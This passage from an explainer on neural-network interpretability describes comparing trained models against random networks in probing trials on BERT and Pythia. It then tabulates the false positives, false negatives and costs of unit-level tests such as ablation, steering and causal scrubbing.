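They tried this with $B = 20$. The lowest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048, so a result is significant at the usual 5% level only if the trained network beats every random one.

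In one trial, a simple classifier used the activity in each layer of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. It did much better than guessing on every layer, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks. When the classifier had to predict parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. In a third trial, the task was to predict the locations of places from their names. The final layers of a small Pythia model clearly beat versions with the same word vectors but random weights elsewhere. Comparison with random networks can therefore filter out weak findings without rejecting stronger ones.

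All three trials used classifiers that read the model's activity, so they test observational evidence. Méloux and colleagues suggest how to extend the comparison to causal methods, for example by taking $T$ to be how well a selected group of components reproduces the model's behaviour, but they didn't try this. They also call the comparison "a very low bar". An explanation that fits a trained network better than any random one reflects something that training produced, but may still describe it wrongly.

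### The tests side by side

The table compares the main tests for a single unit. A false positive passes the test although the claim in the second column is false, and a false negative fails although the claim is true.

| Test | Claim it supports | Typical false positive | Typical false negative | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The explanation predicts how active the unit is | A broad explanation whose mistakes don't appear in the sample | A correct explanation with a poor simulator | Medium: a model predicts every token |
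| Detection | The explanation predicts which passages activate the unit | A broad explanation tested without hard negatives | A correct explanation that the scorer misapplies | Low: one verdict per passage |
| Ablation score | Simulated activations can replace the real ones | A sample without the texts where the errors matter | A good simulation on the wrong scale | High: simulation plus separate runs for each unit |
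| Ablation | The output depends on the unit in the texts tested | Damage from an unnatural replacement value | Another unit that does the same job | Medium: one extra run per text, or far less with gradients |
| Steering | Adding the unit's direction changes the output as described | A push beyond anything that occurs on real text | A unit that works only in certain contexts or only passes information on | High: new text at several strengths, and a judge to rate it |
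| Swapping activations | The unit carries a difference between two prompts that the output depends on | A change that acts through a normally unused pathway | A job shared among many units, or a unit with the same value on both prompts | Medium: matched prompts and one extra run per pair |
| Causal scrubbing | The model uses only the information that the hypothesis names, in the places it names | Errors that cancel in the average, or two properties that always occur together | A nearly correct hypothesis about a continuous quantity | Very high: many runs, and a hypothesis that someone has to write out in full |
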